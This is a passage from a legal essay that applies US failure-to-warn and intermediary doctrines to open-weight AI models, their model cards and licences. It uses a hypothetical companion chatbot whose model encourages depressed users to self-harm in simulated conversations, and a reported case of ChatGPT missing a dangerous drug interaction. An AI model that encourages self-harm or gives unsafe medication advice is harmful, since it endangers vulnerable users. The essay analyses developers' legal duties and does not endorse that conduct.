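States word the test of adequacy differently, but their versions overlap a good deal. Utah requires a warning to be likely to catch the consumer's attention, to be comprehensible and fairly indicate the specific risks, and to be as intense as the size of the risk justifies. New Mexico's standard jury instruction, *Warning or directions; adequacy* (published in the state's legal database, NMOneSource), has similar requirements for form and clarity and adds that a warning must disclose the nature and extent of the danger. FindLaw's *Dangerous Products Warning Defects* lists five questions from a federal appeals case, *Bradley v. Ameristep* (2015), including whether the seller used an adequate means to convey the message.

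Many model cards are weakest on specificity. A common warning, that the model "may produce harmful content", is true of every chat model, so it gives an engineer no reason to treat one model differently from another. The New Mexico instruction addresses such warnings almost directly. It requires the supplier to specify any harmful consequence that a foreseeable user would not understand from a general warning or from a simple directive not to use the product in a certain way.

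Under that instruction, a list of banned uses is also a weak warning. A company that reads "not for medical use" learns that the developer disapproves of the use, but not what goes wrong. OpenAI's statement that its gpt-oss models do not replace a medical professional at least identifies the setting, but not what kind of error to expect or how often. NVIDIA's list of the filming conditions that cause errors in its video model describes the hazard better. It gives much less information about severity, which is what a buyer most needs to know about a model that may guide a vehicle.

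A hypothetical warning for the companion chatbot's model could read: "In 2,000 simulated month-long conversations with users who described severe depression, the model encouraged self-harm in 62; with the linked filter running, it did so in 4." This identifies the people at risk, the injury, and how often the model encouraged it. An engineer can show these figures to a manager who worries that the filter slows replies. The manager then has to decide whether faster replies are worth 58 more conversations in which the model encourages self-harm. A warning that the model "may produce harmful content" doesn't give the manager the information needed to make that decision.

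Utah law does not require this much detail for every risk. Tracker and Brunswick, which made the boat and its engine, objected that a seller cannot warn of every potential danger. Durrant answered that a warning must be more specific, as well as more intense, when the risk is greater. A developer could therefore cover clumsy translations in a general sentence but would need something close to the invented one for encouragement of self-harm. The court sent back to the trial court the question of whether the companies' warnings were adequate.

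A developer's lawyers may dislike the invented sentence because it records that the company knew of a 3.1% failure rate and released the model anyway. This reasonable worry probably explains some of the vagueness in real model cards. But leaving out the failure rate is also legally risky where courts assume that a maker knows whatever reasonable testing would have found.

The difficulty of measuring failure rates is harder to dismiss. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, observes that AI systems give probabilistic outputs and that their makers struggle to disclose uncertainty and known failures without overstating the risk or making the product look useless. A tyre of the wrong size bursts for the same reason every time, whereas a chat model's failure rate holds only for the conversations that the developer simulated, and a different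 system prompt or fine-tuning can change it. An honest version of the invented sentence would have to describe the test conditions and add that the figures stop applying once someone retrains the model.

Some scholars think plaintiffs should have to be specific too. According to a review on the legal scholarship site Jotwell, James Henderson and Aaron Twerski, who drafted the products Restatement, want to require the plaintiff to propose a "reasonable alternative warning", much as many states require a reasonable alternative design. Feasel's expert did something like this by drafting a sample warning, and Brunswick's own safety manager testified that an explicit warning about the circling boat would probably lead more drivers to wear the lanyard. Against a model developer, the plaintiff would need an expert to run the tests that the developer skipped. This is much easier with published weights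 than with a hosted model, because the expert can download the same file.

### Prominent, understandable and delivered to someone who can act

On Feasel's boat, a red sign warned of carbon monoxide and a red label warned about the propeller. Only a black and white checklist near the throttle mentioned the lanyard, and nothing on it marked the lanyard as more important than the other items.

Model cards often put warnings where users can miss them. OpenAI put its medical caution at the end of a paragraph promoting its models. Other developers put safety information below the benchmark scores and installation commands, which are what most visitors came for. Some engineers never open the page because they can load a model by typing its name into their code. To reach them, a developer could put the warning in the sample code they copy, or make them acknowledge it before the download begins. NVIDIA's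 tick-box covers the licence but not the limitations listed on the card, which a hurried visitor can scroll past.

Whether a warning is understandable depends on who will foreseeably read it. A developer that publishes a model small enough to run on a home computer can foresee readers such as a two-person start-up whose code came mostly from an AI assistant. Unlike a machine-learning engineer, such a reader may not know what a guardrail is. NVIDIA says that users are responsible for "implementing guardrails" but does not specify which ones. OpenAI's advice about extra safeguards is similarly incomplete.

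A warning also has to reach someone who can do something about the danger. The subscriber in the app case could not have installed a filter, and a person with severe depression is not well placed to act on a notice about model behaviour. The engineer read the card and could act on it, so this developer did fairly well at delivering the warning.

It is less clear that the rest of the card was adequate. Its advice to run a filter, with a link to a free one, is better than what most cards offer. But the card described the hazard only as a tendency to "respond badly" to people in distress, which could equally mean awkward sympathy or encouragement of self-harm. A jury applying Utah's scale could reasonably find that too mild for an injury of this kind. It could also find that an engineer who reads about distressed users and a safety filter in the same paragraph needs no further explanation. Adequacy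 is usually a question for the jury, so a developer with a borderline card cannot count on ending the case before trial.

### Too many warnings

Courts have long resisted exhaustive warnings, though a cautious developer might list everything that could go wrong because a vague card may fail. Durrant accepted that warnings lose force when they become too broad or too inclusive. A New York court described excessive warnings as "drowning out cautions against latent dangers" that a user might not know about. The passage appears in Mondaq's *New Strategies For Winning Dismissal Of A Failure To Warn Claim*, an article for defence lawyers.

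Some scholars think courts encourage the excessive warnings they object to by finding warnings inadequate too readily, which leads sellers to add more in self-defence. Geistfeld discusses this criticism in *Inadequate Product Warnings and Causation*. After an accident, it is easy to write a warning that would have prevented it, and nobody at trial has to read the many other warnings that the same reasoning would have required. Comment i contains a caution against such hindsight: a plaintiff who can imagine a better warning has not thereby proved that the actual one was inadequate.

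Model developers are strongly tempted to over-warn, because a general-purpose model can fail in thousands of ways and adding another line to a web page is easy. But a model card is more flexible than a label on a tyre, so the developer can put the two or three gravest hazards at the top and the rest on a linked page. If the developer instead lists self-harm twenty-third, among minor problems such as outdated facts and poor rhymes, it has technically disclosed the danger but made readers less likely to notice it.

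This argument most helps a developer that measured and described its model's worst hazards but left out a minor one that later hurt somebody. It does not help a developer whose model card contains only one generic sentence.

### Whether the warnings exist and travel

Most model cards are far from having too many warnings. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani et al., 2024) covers the 74,970 models that Hugging Face hosted in October 2022. Only 32,111 of them, about 43%, had a card, though these accounted for 90.5% of downloads. A keyword search found a section on limitations in 17.4% of the cards and a section on training in 74.3%. For the top 100 models, the figure for limitations was 39%. A keyword search can miss a warning under another heading, so the true share was probably somewhat higher. The data are also four years old.

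The content of those limitations sections is a bigger problem for developers than their absence. In the top 100, about 89% of the sections contained disclaimers, such as a statement that a model "should not be considered a clinical diagnostic tool". Across the whole collection, well under a third discussed the model's own weaknesses. Disclaimers show whom the developer will blame for an injury but are of limited use in preventing one. Safety specialists generally find that warnings work better when they are specific rather than vague, and when they are meant to protect users rather than to avoid liability.

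Later studies suggest that cards have become more common but not thorough. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) collected data on 1.86 million models and found cards for 67% of them, with a median length of about 238 words. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) scored 100 cards by category. More than 90 covered the model's architecture, but only about 60 mentioned unsuitable uses. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) tested 97,940 automatically generated inventories of models' components and documents and found that the model-card part was 19.5% complete on average. Such inventories may miss warnings written in ordinary prose, and the three samples differ too much to show a trend.

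Large developers' model cards are usually far longer than the Hugging Face average, which includes many hobby projects. But deployers often start from a derivative model, so the derivative's card matters as much as the original's. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent model's card was on average about twice as long as its derivative's. About 30% of derivative models had cards with wording that marked them as automatically generated. The researchers measured length, not safety content, so they could not tell how often a warning had disappeared or how often a short card linked to the full one.

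According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 7% of model downloads go to models that people have adapted at least twice. Someone who downloads one of these must either rely on the people who adapted it to have copied the original developer's warnings, or trace the model back to find them.

Licences should be passed on more reliably than model cards, since copying them is often a legal condition of use. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) reports that 12.1% of models on Hugging Face carry a responsible AI licence, which forbids listed harmful uses, while 61.5% carry ordinary open-source licences. Models whose licences include acceptable-use policies have made up a growing share of downloads. But the restrictions seem to disappear in later derivatives. In Laufer and colleagues' data, derivative models had a different licence from their parent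 in 15% of about 320,000 cases, mostly with looser terms. For example, the terms for Google's Gemma models require anyone who passes on a derivative to pass on the agreement too, but when Gemma derivatives change licence, they most often switch to Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which restricts uses.

Applications drop even more of the models' licence terms. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) searched public code on GitHub for the names of 9,112 popular models, then checked that the code loaded the model and did not merely mention it. In 35.5% of model-to-application links, the application had a permissive licence that dropped restrictive terms in the model's licence. Where the model had a licence specific to machine learning, with limits on use, only 0.4% of links kept a licence of that kind.

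That last figure may overstate the problem, because many of these programs contain only the model's name and fetch the weights from Hugging Face when someone runs them. Their developers arguably distribute no model, and users can still look up the original page. However, the warning is no more effective in practice, because people who install the program do not see the restrictions unless they look for them.

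A second audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), looked at models under the simplest licences, whose main condition is that people copy the licence text and a copyright notice. Of the models labelled with such a licence, 95.8% lacked the full text in their own files. Even when a model had complete licence documents, only 5.75% of the applications built on it kept a proper notice. Yet 74.2% of the applications had complete licence documents for their own code, so their developers knew how to do this but did not do it for the model.

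The audits cover copyright notices, not safety warnings, and a careful company might drop the notice but still act on the warning. Still, keeping a notice takes a minute and is legally required. People who skip that step are unlikely to reliably pass on several paragraphs about self-harm that no licence obliges them to copy. The audits also cover only public code, while the companion app's code would almost certainly be private. Private companies have lawyers more often than hobbyists do, and might behave better.

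### Whether anybody acts on them

None of these studies counted how many deployers install the filter that a card recommends, the number a court would most want in the app case. Laufer and colleagues found that the most downloaded model in their data was a detector of sexually explicit images, which they think people may use for content moderation. This suggests real demand for filters. But download counts do not show how many companies use the detector, because one company can download it many times. They also do not show whether anyone runs it alongside an image generator.

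Evidence on whether readers change their behaviour after reading a card is just as limited. Liang and colleagues tested whether cards affect downloads. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and the team compared the change in their weekly downloads with the change for 92 similar models. Downloads of the newly documented models rose moderately. Readers apparently notice and like cards, and careful documentation does not seem to deter customers, which is commercially encouraging for developers. However, the team did not examine whether anyone used a model more safely as a result.

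Each card in the experiment took about 40 minutes to write and ran to roughly 600 words. A plaintiff could point to how little time that is when a court weighs the burden of a better warning against the harm it might have prevented. This argument is stronger when the developer left a known hazard off the card than when the card lacked rates that nobody had measured, because testing a model on thousands of simulated conversations would take much longer.

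Cases outside AI give mixed evidence on whether people heed warnings. The Texas court quoted one of its earlier decisions, in which it had observed that people quite often fail to follow basic warnings, but Brunswick's safety manager expected more drivers to wear the lanyard if they knew what it was for. A model card has an advantage over the warnings on both products because its reader is usually at a desk choosing software, not doing physical work. Its disadvantage is that an engineer who skips the filter puts someone else at risk, while the mechanic and the boat driver risk injuring themselves.

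### Warning people after the release

A developer may learn of a danger only after thousands of people have the weights. Section 10 of the products Restatement covers this situation for commercial sellers and distributors. A reasonable seller would warn after the sale if four conditions hold:

- The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
- The seller can identify the people who need the warning, and can assume that they don't know about the risk.
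- The seller can get the warning to them effectively, and they can act on it.
- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

Most states now recognise some duty of this kind, though a few have refused. The case in which Massachusetts adopted section 10 shows how the duty can fail to help a plaintiff. Ariens sold a snow blower in 1966, and studies published in 1971 and 1975 revealed its dangers. John Lewis bought the machine second-hand in 1982, too late for a notice sent in the 1970s to have reached him, and lost four fingers to it in 1988. Cordy held that Ariens owed Lewis no warning after the sale because he belonged to a "universe too diffuse and too large" for the company to identify.

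Developers of open weights seem to face the same problem on a larger scale in reaching existing users, since strangers copy the weights without limit and leave no contact details. But while Ariens sold that snow blower once, a developer whose model is still on Hugging Face distributes it again with every download. Anyone who downloads the model after the danger comes to light is a new recipient, and the ordinary duty under section 2(c) applies to what the developer knows on that day. At a minimum, the developer should correct the card promptly, which takes little effort and doesn't require a list of users.

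People who already have the weights are harder to reach, but some can be traced. Hugging Face records declared links between derivative models and their parents, so a developer can find many of the people who adapted its model. Jewitt and colleagues found 136,375 GitHub entries that loaded one of about 7,000 models, using little more than the site's own search and an automatic check of the code. A developer could repeat that search for one model and post a notice on each project. The search would miss private apps, including the companion chatbot, so the developer could reach the company behind one only if that company had registered for the download or signed up for updates.

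Developers also have difficulty learning which failures to warn about, because they depend largely on user reports and published research. A company like Amazon, which hosts the model it gives away, may also see failures on its own service. It would then have trouble arguing that it could not have known about them in the downloaded copies.

In the app case, suppose researchers show, a month before the injury, that the model tends to encourage self-harm in conversations lasting several weeks. The developer has the company's email address from the download form but sends nothing. All four conditions appear to be met, because the risk is grave, the company may not know of it, sending an email takes little effort, and the company could turn on the filter that day. If the developer never asked for an address, the claim is much weaker, which gives developers an unwelcome reason not to ask. A plaintiff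 could respond that, because the developer could never recall the model, it was careless not to offer a way to receive safety notices, but no rule in section 10 settles that argument.

Massachusetts's lower appeals court suggested in Lewis's case that a danger might be so urgent, and affect so many people, that a manufacturer would have to warn second-hand owners through the internet and the press. A model that reliably gave lethal dosing advice might qualify. The duty covers warnings about substantial risks but not news of safety improvements, so a developer need not tell users of version 1 that version 2 is somewhat safer. However, if it built version 2 because version 1 was hurting people, it would have to tell those users about the harm.

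A model card does little to prevent deliberate misuse. Someone who uses a model to harass a neighbour already knows the danger, and the neighbour can't act on a notice about model weights. Publicly announcing that deleting a few lines disables the image filter might even teach others how to do it. The developer can warn the people who build on its model in good faith, but it has to hope that they pass the warning on to most of the public.

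## When a developer may rely on the companies that build on its model

In the app case, the developer warned the company but not the subscriber. It can argue that this was enough, because only the company could install the filter and the company should have looked after its own customers. American courts accept arguments of this kind under several doctrines, which developed in cases about prescription drugs, industrial materials and machine parts. Justice Corrigan called the terminology "notoriously confusing" in the Supreme Court of California's *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc.* (2016). The doctrines have different conditions, though, so a developer that fails under one may still succeed under another.

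### The doctor between the drug company and the patient

Under the learned intermediary rule, a drug company normally meets its duty to warn patients by warning the doctors who prescribe the drug. A New York court applied an early version in 1948, when it dismissed a claim over the death of a 13-month-old child after an overdose of a prescription suppository. The rule's name comes from the Eighth Circuit's *Sterling Drug, Inc., a Corp. v. Maxine F. Cornish* (1967), which courts usually date to 1966.

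Maxine Cornish took chloroquine, which Sterling sold as Aralen, every day for about four years. The drug destroys part of the retina in a few people, including Cornish, whose sight it permanently damaged. Sterling argued that it had no duty to warn about such a rare reaction. The court disagreed, because a doctor who knew which symptoms to look for would have an excellent chance of preventing the injury. Cornish won, and the case brought the phrase "learned intermediary" into the law as a reason for a company to warn.

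In 1960 Sterling added a warning about the eye damage to a product card that its sales representatives handed out to doctors, much as a developer might quietly edit a model card. But the jury could find that doctors did not regularly consult these cards. Sterling wrote to every doctor only in January 1963, a month after Cornish had stopped taking the drug. It also blamed her doctors for not keeping up with the medical literature. The court held that their failings did not excuse Sterling if it had not made reasonable efforts to warn them.

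Under section 6(d) of the products Restatement, the modern rule for prescription drugs and medical devices, the manufacturer must give reasonable warnings to health-care providers "who are in a position to reduce the risks of harm". If it knows or has reason to know that they will not be in that position, it must warn the patient. Mass vaccination is the standard example. In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (Merrill, 1968), a Ninth Circuit case, a man contracted polio after taking a vaccine at a public clinic in West Yellowstone, Montana. No doctor there weighed the risks for each person, so the court held that the manufacturer had to make sure the people taking the vaccine were warned.

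Manufacturers can still be liable under the rule. In *Himes v. Somatics, LLC*, Groban (2024) explained for the California Supreme Court that a manufacturer still owes the patient a general duty of care and fulfils it by adequately warning the doctor. The patient can sue the manufacturer if that warning is inadequate, but has a claim against the doctor instead if the warning is adequate and the doctor doesn't pass it on.

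Michelle Himes had 26 sessions of electroconvulsive therapy for severe depression and alleged that they caused permanent brain damage and memory loss. The evidence showed that her doctor would have recommended the treatment even if Somatics, the device's maker, had given a stronger warning. The court held that she could still prove causation if her doctor would have passed the stronger warning on and a prudent person in her position would then have refused treatment. By analogy, a developer with a vague model card might not escape liability just because an app company would have used the model anyway. But a plaintiff would find it harder to show that the app company would have passed a stronger warning on, because it has no established duty like a doctor's duty to tell patients about material risks before treatment.

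### Advertising and the revolt against the rule

In 1991, Wyeth began advertising Norplant, a contraceptive implanted in the upper arm, directly to women on television and in magazines such as *Glamour*. The women who sued said the advertisements praised its convenience and never mentioned that removing the capsules could cause pain and permanent scars. Wyeth answered that it had to warn only doctors.

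O'Hern (1999), in *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories Inc*, rejected that answer for the New Jersey Supreme Court. The rule had rested on four premises: courts did not want to undermine patients' trust in their doctors, doctors made the decisions, manufacturers could not reach patients, and the subject was too complex for patients to understand. O'Hern thought only the last premise might still hold once a company advertised to patients. The industry had spent $1.3 billion on consumer advertising in 1998, so it could hardly claim that it was unable to reach them. The court softened the result by presuming a warning adequate if the company had followed the federal drug regulator's rules.

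Few developers advertise open weights on that scale. But a developer that promotes a small model as something anyone can run at home has chosen to deal with the public, and can't easily argue that it expected an engineer between it and the user. It also wouldn't have the presumption that drug companies have, because no American agency approves model cards.

In *State ex rel. Johnson & Johnson v. Karl* (2007), West Virginia's highest court went further and refused to adopt the rule at all, calling its justifications "largely outdated and unpersuasive" (West Virginia Judiciary, 2023). The court pointed to patients' use of the internet and to consumer drug advertising, which had grown from $12 million in 1989 to $2.38 billion in 2001. In a concurring opinion, Starcher (2007) added that the rule had so many exceptions that no one could apply it fairly.

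The decision had many critics. The Federalist Society's *West Virginia Supreme Court Strikes Down Learned Intermediary Rule* objected that the court had relied on consumer advertising in a case that involved none, and noted that no other state had followed *Perez* in the eight years between the two decisions. The West Virginia Legislature restored the rule in 2016. Under its *Adequate pharmaceutical warnings*, a plaintiff must prove that the manufacturer unreasonably failed to warn health-care providers. According to Mondaq's *New and Noteworthy*, the legislature adopted the Restatement's version without its exceptions. The statute covers only prescription drugs and medical devices, so it does not protect the developer of a general chat model.

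### Who resembles a doctor

In the arguments over advertising, judges had to explain why a doctor's involvement should protect a drug company. Four features of the doctor's role seem to matter most for AI. The doctor has a licence and the training to understand the warning, makes a judgment about one particular patient, and owes that patient a duty. The patient also can't lawfully get the drug without a prescription. The table compares three users of open weights with the doctor.

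| | Companion-app company | Hospital | Anonymous downloader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed expert | No licence needed | Yes, though in medicine and not in machine learning | Unknown |
| Judgment about the person at risk | None; every subscriber gets the same chatbot | Yes, if a clinician reviews the output | None |
| Duty to that person | Ordinary reasonable care | Professional duty, which patients enforce through malpractice suits | Ordinary reasonable care |
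| Controlled access | Anyone can subscribe | The hospital controls its own tool, but anyone can download the model | None |

The app company may employ excellent engineers, but nobody there decides whether a particular subscriber with a history of depression should talk to the chatbot every night. The company does owe its customers reasonable care, which will matter under other doctrines, but its role is still very different from that of a doctor, who examines a patient and can refuse to prescribe.

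Developers have a much stronger case for relying on hospitals, but only for some uses. In *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, Etkin and Joralemon (2026) distinguish AI that assists a clinician, for example by flagging drug interactions in a patient's record, from AI that advises patients directly. They think the learned intermediary rule may still protect the developer against failure-to-warn claims when the AI assists a clinician. The reason for that protection disappears when the AI advises patients directly, because no clinician stands between the developer and the patient.

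In one of Etkin and Joralemon's examples, researchers asked ChatGPT whether a patient could safely take Paxlovid, a Covid treatment, with the heart drug verapamil. ChatGPT reported no interaction, although the combination can cause dangerously low blood pressure. Etkin and Joralemon expect any prescriber to recognise the danger, but a patient at home might not. They also cite a 2024 survey of 2,406 American adults, in which 21.5% had used ChatGPT for health information and nearly a third of those users had changed their medication because of it.

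A hospital can let patients use an open model directly by connecting it to a chat window. The developer might argue that it expected clinicians to review the answers. Under the reasoning of section 6(d), that argument would succeed only if the developer had no reason to know otherwise, and the developer of a model built for conversation has an obvious reason to expect that some hospitals will let patients talk to it.

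Some scholars doubt that the rule fits even when a clinician reviews everything. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* argues that the rule assumes the doctor is well placed to check the product. A busy clinician is less able than the developer to detect when a language model has produced a fluent but invented chain of evidence. Duffourc and Gerke (2024), in *Decoding U.S. Tort Liability in Healthcare’s Black-Box AI Era*, observe that users who can't see how a system reached its conclusion may be unable to recognise its mistakes. *Beyond Automation* treats the rule as a useful analogy for clinical AI, but not as a solution that courts can adopt unchanged.

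Opacity alone seems a weak reason to abandon the rule. Doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials show how often those drugs help and harm. A clinician could use an opaque model in the same way if the developer published its error rates for the task.

The law firm Winston & Strawn's *A New Intermediary* (2025) suggests that the reasoning behind the rule could extend to AI that advises patients on its own, since some systems can provide information about medicines that patients lack. But doctors are suitable intermediaries partly because of their expertise and partly because, unlike a model, they can be sued by a patient for failing to pass on a warning.

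The rule still applies mostly in medicine, although the RISE Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would give developers related protection when other professionals use their tools. Most deployers are not licensed professionals, so a developer that relies on them has to look to the law on industrial suppliers.

### Buyers who already know the danger

Under the sophisticated intermediary rule, a supplier may sometimes rely on a knowledgeable buyer to warn or protect others. The rule comes from comment n to section 388 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts. A warning to the buyer is enough only if it gives reasonable assurance that the information will reach the people whose safety depends on it. The drafters thought modern life would be "intolerable" if nobody could rely on others to do what they normally do, particularly when it is their duty. Comment i to section 2 of the products Restatement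 restates the test, and the Utah court used that comment in the boat case.

A California appeals court applied comment n to ski equipment in *Persons v. Salomon North America* (1990). Salomon's bindings did not release properly with certain untreated plastic boots. Salomon told a rental shop how to recognise and treat those boots but did not warn individual skiers. The court held that informing the shop was enough, because Salomon had no effective way to reach the skiers and the shop had its own legal duty to them. The case helps model developers because Salomon relied on the shop to fix the problem as well as to pass on a warning, and the subscriber in the app case also needed a working filter more than a notice.

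*Webb* shows how the defence can fail. In the 1970s, Special Electric arranged sales of crocidolite, the most toxic kind of asbestos, to Johns-Manville, the country's largest maker of asbestos products. Traces of it ended up in cement pipe that William Webb handled as a warehouseman and driver. In 2011, doctors diagnosed him with mesothelioma, a fatal cancer. The jury assigned 18% of the fault to Special Electric and 49% to Johns-Manville. The trial judge overturned the verdict against Special Electric, which had argued that a buyer as expert as Johns-Manville needed no warning.

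The Supreme Court of California sided with Webb. To use the defence, a supplier must prove that it adequately warned the buyer, or that it knew the buyer was aware, or should have been aware, of the specific danger. It must also prove that it actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to warn the people who would later encounter the product. Johns-Manville had known since the 1930s that asbestos was hazardous, but no evidence established that it knew how much more dangerous crocidolite was than other types of asbestos, and at least one Special Electric salesman had told customers that it was safer. No evidence suggested that Special Electric had relied on Johns-Manville to warn anyone.

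Courts elsewhere have also generally required a warning about the particular hazard. *Webb* cites the Texas Supreme Court's *Humble Sand & Gravel v. Gomez* (2004) on this point, although Texas calls the defence "learned intermediary". California makes a narrow exception for buyers who should already know of the hazard. Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye, joined by Justice Chin, would have required the supplier either to warn the buyer or to know that the buyer was actually aware of the danger, because warning a direct buyer takes so little effort. A model developer can give a warning with even less effort by adding a line to the model card.

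In the app case, a company that knows only that chatbots make mistakes is in roughly the same position as Johns-Manville, which knew that asbestos dust was harmful. The developer would therefore probably have to rely on its model card, which has only mild wording about people in distress.

### Relying on someone the developer has never met

Even if the model card was adequate, the developer must show that it relied on the app company, which downloaded the weights without ever contacting the developer.

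The developer can reasonably argue that it relied on the app company. It recommended a filter and provided one free, which suggests that it planned the release assuming deployers would use it. Under *Webb*, a jury may infer actual reliance from circumstantial evidence. The app company owed its subscribers reasonable care, and a supplier may ordinarily presume that other businesses will do their duty. The *Webb* court also accepted that a supplier of raw materials often cannot practically reach the people who use the finished product.

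However, the court expected the circumstantial evidence to come from the parties' dealings with each other, and this developer and this company had never dealt with each other. Whether reliance is reasonable depends partly on what the supplier knows, or should know, about the buyer's expertise, its reputation for care and its willingness to warn. A developer can't assess any of these for a company it doesn't know. It might instead rely on what deployers usually do. If a survey showed that 95% of companion apps ran the recommended filter, a developer could reasonably expect the next app to run it, but nobody has published such a figure.

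Deployers' financial motives also weaken the argument for relying on them. Under *Webb*, courts consider whether a manufacturer has reason to hide a danger because a warning would make its product less attractive. The app company had a similar reason for leaving out the filter. A supplier also cannot reasonably ignore known facts that indicate a substantial risk that the buyer will fail to warn. Copies of Ergo without its safeguards appeared the day after release, so Amazon could hardly claim to trust every downloader. But those copies are poor evidence of how an established company would behave, and a court should not treat all deployers alike because some hobbyists removed the safeguards.

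The seriousness of the risk probably decides many of these cases. A developer can reasonably leave minor risks to unknown companies, but for a risk such as encouragement of self-harm, it needs more than hope that they will deal with it. The Supreme Court of California wrote that a supplier of something extremely dangerous may have to ask how the buyer handles warnings. A model developer could ask commercial users to register, describe their product and confirm which filter they run. This would inconvenience users and miss companies that start from someone else's derivative model, but it would give the developer some evidence that it actually relied on the companies that registered.

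Cantil-Sakauye doubted that suppliers today are as cut off from end users as courts assumed in older cases, given advances in information technology. Her point applies more strongly to chat models than to asbestos. Special Electric could not print a label on fibres inside a cement pipe, but the developer of a chat model can train it to display a helpline number when a user mentions self-harm, or a caution when a conversation turns to medication. A deployer can remove this training, deliberately or by accident, but an unaltered model gives the user the warning along with its answers. A developer that never tried this would have a weaker argument that it could not warn users directly.

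### Raw materials and machine parts

Developers sometimes describe an open model as a raw material that other companies turn into products. American law has a bulk supplier rule for such materials. In *Artiglio v. General Electric* (1998), women sued over breast implants made with General Electric's silicone compounds. A California appeals court held that the company had no duty to warn them, even though it knew how the buyer was using its silicone. The court set four conditions:

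- The material is not inherently dangerous.
- The supplier sells it in bulk to a sophisticated buyer.
- The buyer substantially changes it while making the finished product.
- The supplier has only a limited role in developing that product.

Most open-weight developers could meet the last condition. Whether they meet the third depends on the deployer. A company that retrains a model heavily on its own data has changed it, but the companion-app company only added a new interface to the original weights. The developer also can't be sure that the buyer is sophisticated, because a two-person start-up can download the same file as a bank.

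The Restatement's drafters wrote that a basic material such as sand or kerosene "cannot be defectively designed". Model weights don't fit that description well, since safety training involves design choices. Developers get more help from the drafters' practical concern that suppliers would otherwise have to become experts in a multitude of finished products made by companies they could not control. A general-purpose model may end up in more kinds of product than sand does, and its developer cannot study them all.

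Section 5 of the products Restatement addresses this concern for components generally. The supplier of a component is liable if the component itself was defective and caused the injury. It is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the finished product, the integration made that product defective, and the defect caused the injury. Otherwise, the maker of the finished product is liable. If a sophisticated buyer uses a component for a special purpose to which it is not suited, the supplier need not warn the buyer or the buyer's customers about the resulting danger.

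A developer that calls its model a component is still responsible for a bad model card. Corrigan noted in *Webb* that a dangerous product is defective if it lacks adequate warnings, even if it is a raw material that nobody designed. The developer therefore has to show that the model was a sound part, and one sensible way to judge this is by the uses for which the developer offers it. If a company used a general chat model to set insulin doses, the developer could call that a special purpose, but it could not say so of companionship, because a chat model is made for conversation. NVIDIA would have similar difficulty calling a carmaker's use of its Cosmos model a special purpose, because the model card lists autonomous vehicles among the uses.

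The missing filter is harder to classify. A developer could compare its model to an engine sold without a guard because the right guard depends on the machine. A filter strict enough for a children's tutor would block material that a crime novelist or a toxicologist needs, so leaving the choice to deployers makes sense. But no ordinary product needs a model that encourages a depressed user to self-harm. A plaintiff would call that tendency a defect in the model itself, and the argument seems strong if the developer could have trained it out.

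The plaintiff's expert can partly test whether the model itself is defective by running the original model without the app company's system prompt and simulating two months of conversation. If the model still encourages self-harm, it looks defective. If it does so only when the prompt tells it to agree with everything the user says, the app company looks more at fault.

A developer with a sound model can still become liable if it takes a substantial part in integrating the model into another company's product. Publishing weights with general instructions probably does not count as taking a substantial part. Sending engineers to fine-tune the model for a companion app probably does, and the plaintiff in *Garcia* made a component claim against Google based on its alleged involvement with the chatbot company. OpenAI reduces this risk by refusing to help with the setup of gpt-oss. This gives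 developers a reason not to help, since one that helps a customer install a filter may take on more legal risk than one that ignores the customer's requests. But good help also prevents injuries, and section 5 makes a supplier liable only if the integration it took part in made the product defective.

### The best and worst cases for reliance

A developer would have its best case for reliance if a hospital signed a contract before using an open model to flag drug interactions. The developer would supply error rates for that task and describe the kinds of interaction the model tends to miss. The hospital would agree to have a pharmacist or doctor check every prescription independently, to repeat the tests after any fine-tuning, and to report failures. The clinicians would be licensed, would make a judgment about each patient, and could be sued for malpractice if they were careless. The contract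 would also be evidence that the developer relied on the clinicians.

If the model then missed an interaction of a kind the developer had disclosed, and the pharmacist skipped the check, the patient would have a much stronger claim for failure to warn against the hospital than against the developer. The developer would lose much of that protection if it learned that the hospital had begun sending the model's answers straight to patients and did nothing. Open release allows this kind of contract but does not require one, so the hospital could instead download the model without telling anyone.

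The sophisticated intermediary defence is weakest when an anonymous person deletes the image filter to harass a neighbour. That person has no known expertise, has no contract with the developer beyond a licence they ignored, and intends the harm. The developer would have to prove that it actually relied on this person to protect the neighbour, and no sensible jury would believe that.

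## When a warning cannot replace a safer design or a safer release

A developer that adequately warned the right company can still lose a lawsuit, because the injured person may sue over the model itself or how the developer released it. In the app case, the plaintiff could accept that the company knew all about the filter and argue that the developer should not have left the company to install it.

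Comment l to section 2 of the products Restatement, which *Remove Child Before Washing* quotes, supports that argument. If a maker can reasonably design a risk out of its product, it must do so rather than rely on a warning that leaves "a significant residuum" of the risk. If no safer design is reasonably available, adequate warnings are normally enough. In the Texas tyre case, Martinez likewise won on the tyre's design, although its label was excellent.

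Some model faults probably belong in the second group. If no known training method stops a video model from misreading blurred footage, its developer can do little more than describe the problem. The companion chatbot is different because the developer already had a filter that would probably have caught the harmful exchange. The developer's warning did not reduce the risk to subscribers of companies that skipped the filter.

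### The filter as optional equipment

Older cases about machines and vehicles involve makers that sold a safety device separately or left the buyer to find one. *When Buyers Choose and Manufacturers Pay*, a guide by the law firm FBT Gibbons, sorts the courts into three groups. Some hold that a maker cannot pass its duty to make the product safe on to the buyer, some let an informed buyer choose whether to get the device, and the rest weigh risks and benefits case by case. The products liability scholar David Owen, quoted in the trade magazine In Compliance, called this area of law "muddled and quite sparse".

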